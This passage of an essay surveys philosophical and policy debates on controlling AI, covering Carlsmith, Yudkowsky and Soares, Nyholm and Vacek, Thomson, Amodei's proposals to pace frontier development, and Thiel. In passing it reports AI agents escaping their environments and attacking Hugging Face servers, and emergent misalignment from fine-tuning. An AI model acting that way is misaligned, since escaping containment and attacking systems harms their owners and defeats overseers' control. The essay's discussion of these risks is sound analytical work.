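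The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much shorter argument. He says advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is frightening. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but thinks it helps people see the problem, and adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Unlike chimpanzees, who never chose what humans would want, AI developers choose the training data and can discard a model they dislike. People turned wolves into dogs through a similar process, but they had thousands of years to do it, and a dangerous wolf could harm only a few people.

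People have plenty of experience with subordinates who understand them and work against them, such as treasurers who embezzle and generals who overthrow their governments. This history is a better guide to AI than the history of dams. Governments and companies responded with audits, divided commands and rules that require two officers to launch a missile. These methods offer limited comfort, because they rely on overseers who are about as intelligent as the people they check and much more numerous.

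The best objection to Yudkowsky and Soares is that they infer too much from how little anyone knows. If a superintelligent system would be unlike anything in history, people have little evidence about what its goals would be, and therefore little support for a claim as strong as "almost certainly fatal". Researchers have also found some bad behaviour easy to undo, as OpenAI's team did with one case of emergent misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such repairs to work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. Nobody can test this safely, which is a reason for caution but does not make their prediction more likely to be true.

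### Whether alignment is another bid for mastery

Carlsmith takes up a different worry in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, which he condensed into a Stanford lecture in October 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He uses *deep atheism* to mean a fundamental mistrust of both nature and "bare intelligence". A deep atheist doesn't expect the universe or a clever machine to be kind unless somebody makes it so. People in Hans Blumenberg's history were in much the same position when they could no longer rely on the order of the world.

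Carlsmith observes that this mistrust can lead people to want extreme control over the universe. In Yudkowsky's story, both the humans and the AIs want it. Carlsmith then asks why people should mistrust only machines. If a small error in an AI's values would make the future worthless once the AI remade the world, a small difference between two people's values should be just as dangerous if one of them could remake it. Someone who accepts this reasoning has grounds to distrust his neighbours, and even his own children. The attempt to control AI would become an attempt to control everyone, as C. S. Lewis expected. Carlsmith devotes one of the essays to Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*.

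In another essay, Carlsmith says he is sympathetic to many aspects of Yudkowsky's view. He wants people to treat AI systems with some gentleness and respect, and to keep the liberal habit of living alongside others with different values. He also recognizes that gentleness can be dangerous, and discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among Alaskan grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one killed him in 2003.

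When Carlsmith posted the introduction on the forum LessWrong, one reader agreed with most of the series but wrote that, although building on niceness and boundaries would be lovely, "no such viable plan exists". Tolerance among people has worked partly because no one person can overpower everyone else. An AI system that could do so would have to tolerate others voluntarily, and its makers would need to have given it that disposition, so Carlsmith's alternative still requires a good deal of alignment.

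The charge that alignment is a bid for total control is true of only some kinds of alignment. A company that trains an assistant to follow instructions and accept being switched off wants control over one product, much as a carmaker wants brakes that work. Stuart Russell's machine is useful because it leaves open the question of what people want. A project to write values into a superintelligence once and let it arrange the future to fit them would be much closer to what Lewis feared, even if the values were good.

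Control over a machine may also be objectionable in itself. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) points out that people who worry about AI usually treat more control as better, yet most people admire self-control and condemn complete control over another person. Nyholm thinks control over an AI system can be a kind of self-control when the system extends its user's agency. A hospital that controls its diagnostic software well would then deserve credit, as a disciplined person does. But he thinks total control over a robot that looks and acts like a human being would symbolise slavery, because the robot represents a person, even though he doubts that such robots will ever have minds like ours. Leaving them uncontrolled might be unsafe, so he advises against building humanoid robots without a very good reason.

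Daniela Vacek, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control, only considerable control. Even a jealous husband who decides whom his wife may meet does not want to decide how often she blinks. People often exercise considerable control over one another without doing wrong. A head of department, for example, can tell a lecturer which course to teach, but not what to believe about God. Vacek suggests that control over a humanoid robot might be acceptable within similar limits, set by the robot's purpose.

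This answers Nyholm's point about symbolism fairly well, since a robot waiter taking orders looks more like a waiter than like a slave. It would be a poor answer if an AI system had a mind, because the lecturer applied for her job and can resign, while developers who train a system to enjoy obeying them have arranged its wishes in advance, much like the technician who offered to adjust a friend's brain.

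Thomson, who reads AI through Heidegger, is suspicious of the urge to control it. He recommends stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to stop new technologies or "gain control" of them before it is too late. He draws on Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear has an object, such as an approaching bear, while anxiety has none and shows that people no longer feel at home in their world. Some of the unease about AI is surely anxiety in this sense. But METR's investigators could name the messages, the servers and the dates in July, so their worry is much closer to fear.

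Thomson doesn't oppose restraint. He credits the dread of nuclear war with teaching governments a simple rule, never to use nuclear weapons again, and thinks people should stay anxious as long as that rule depends on goodwill. His advice to pause and think has little downside if everybody follows it together, but if only the thoughtful companies do, the others will keep building AI.

### Slowing down

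On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for help with this problem, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later gathered 1,386 signatures. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories want an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone at once. They leave open when anyone should use these tools. One signatory adds that a bad implementation could make things worse.

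In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

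His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do for government supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Machiavelli made a similar point about floods, whose damage depends on whether people have built dikes. Amodei still opposes a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits, and might let authoritarian states get ahead.

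In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the danger very small. This is the weak point in Amodei's essay, because a risk can depend on human choices and still be large whatever people choose. A captain can improve his odds in a hurricane by good seamanship, but he would do better to stay in port. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

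The second essay's proposals are more specific. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block unsafe models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work.

The effect of such a wait is clearest in a runaway case like the one I. J. Good described. Suppose a model needs 180 days to build its successor, the successor needs 90, the next 45, and so on. The sum 180 + 90 + 45 + … never exceeds 360 days, so in theory an unlimited number of generations could be built within a year. With a 60-day wait after each model, no more than about six could be built in a year. The wait does not limit the size of each improvement, and a company might evade it by falsely claiming that a new model is only slightly more capable.

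Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. In the same example, that wait would still allow about 26 generations a year. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and says no safety incident prompted the delay.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their reason, that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Its position is surprisingly close to Kulveit's, since neither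 thinks obedient machines are enough to keep people in control.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = *e*^(average loss per word)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it is a doubtful guide to how dangerous a model is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text, so OpenAI would have to rely heavily on the other tests it plans to use.

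A slowdown might also let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it sounds. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely, so an American slowdown would partly slow them too. The estimate is uncertain. China also may not see a slowdown as a friendly gesture. It has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

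### Who restrains the restrainers

The investor Peter Thiel fears the power needed to enforce a slowdown more than he fears AI. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that people's usual answer to dangers such as nuclear weapons and AI is a world government, which would have to watch every computer to prevent dangerous AI. He thinks the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, could come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety.

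Thiel connects this with Bacon in an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the November 2025 issue of the magazine *First Things*. According to a blog's summary of the essay, *Voyages To The End Of The World* (2026), they read *New Atlantis* as a story in which people achieve salvation by mastering nature instead of receiving it as a gift from God, and they think Bacon disguised this project in Christian imagery. The conversion of Bensalem supports their suspicion. Its people become Christians after a pillar of light appears over the sea with a Bible beneath it, but only once a member of Salomon's House has certified that the miracle is genuine.

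Thiel was once much more hopeful about mastery. Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes a 2015 essay in which he says people can and will master the forces of chaos and nature: "The tyranny of Chance will give way to the providence of God." Few modern writers state the hope of abolishing chance so plainly. The two essays are compatible if Thiel objects to who does the mastering, since he could want inventors to conquer nature and still dread a government that claims to protect everyone from them. But Palantir, which he co-founded, sells governments software for combining and searching data about people, so it is awkward for him to complain about surveillance.

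His warning applies better to some kinds of restraint than to others. A leading model now needs huge data centres full of scarce chips, and inspectors could monitor these without reading anyone's messages. This may not last. If a model needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the number by two-thirds every year, it will need about 400 in five years. A government that still wanted to stop people from building it would have to watch many ordinary businesses. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor even small clusters of advanced chips and to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Amodei wants to slow the leading companies and keep them inspected, which takes much less coercive power but may not stop a determined outsider.

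Restraint is also possible without a single body that answers to nobody. Bacon and his rival Edward Coke, the chief justice, quarrelled about this. Bacon wrote that judges should be lions, "but yet lions under the throne", while Coke maintained that the king himself was under the law. King James dismissed Coke in 1616, with Bacon's encouragement, so the courts did not restrain the king for long. Five years later Parliament removed Bacon from office for taking bribes. Divided power is slow and unreliable, but it can hold to account people whom a single ruler would protect.

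Amodei himself is unsure who should hold the power that AI may bring. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. Hans Jonas would have agreed, and would probably have asked why companies should keep producing such power.

### What each position wants to control

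| Position | An AI system | People's own future | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Useful but not enough | Defends it | Does not ask for it |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Defend it, through ordinary safeguards | Defend it and expect people to keep it | Reject it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Think nobody can yet control a superintelligence | Defend it by not building one | Ask for control of advanced chips worldwide |
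| Carlsmith | Defends some of it | Wants people to share it with others | Rejects it |
| Nyholm and Vacek | Defend it within limits | Defend it as part of autonomy | Reject it |
| Thomson | Doubts that more control is the answer | Seeks a freer relation to technology | Rejects it |
| Amodei and the July letter | Defend it and want time to achieve it | Defend it | Do not ask for it |
| Thiel | Fears those who would impose it | Defends it against a world government | Hoped in 2015 that people would master nature and chance |

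None of the people who want to slow or stop AI asks for control over everything, although Yudkowsky and Soares want a great deal of control over chips. The most sweeping hope in the table belongs to Thiel, a critic of restraint. A person can also want to stop a machine from breaking into a company's servers without wanting a world in which nothing unexpected happens. The fear of losing control of AI is therefore not simply the old desire for mastery in a new form.

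### Judging a fear by its origin

Even if the fear did grow out of that desire, it could still be correct. The German chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are poor evidence about molecules, but chemists later tested the idea and confirmed the ring. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*.

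The origin of a belief does matter when nothing else supports it. A man whose father drowned may think every bridge is about to collapse. He would think so whether or not a particular bridge was safe, so his fear isn't evidence about that bridge. If he is also an engineer and has found cracks in the supports, other people should examine the cracks, regardless of why he fears bridges.

Some fears about AI rest on observed events. OpenAI's agents left the environments their makers had put them in, and fine-tuning on insecure code changed how models answered questions about other subjects. Anyone can examine this evidence without knowing what George Grant or Heidegger thought about technology. A forecast that superintelligence has a 10% or a 95% chance of killing everyone rests much more on the forecaster's judgement, so it makes sense to ask what else might have shaped that judgement. It makes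 sense to ask the same about confidence that people can build AI safely. Amodei's hopes for medicine and his company's need for investors do not show that he is wrong to be confident, but both are reasons to ask for the detailed argument that Mowshowitz found missing.

Knowing where a fear comes from can also help people judge a proposed remedy. Someone who notices that he likes being in charge has a reason to check whether his plan involves more power than the danger requires. If inspecting a few dozen data centres would be enough, a proposal to record what everyone types needs some other justification.
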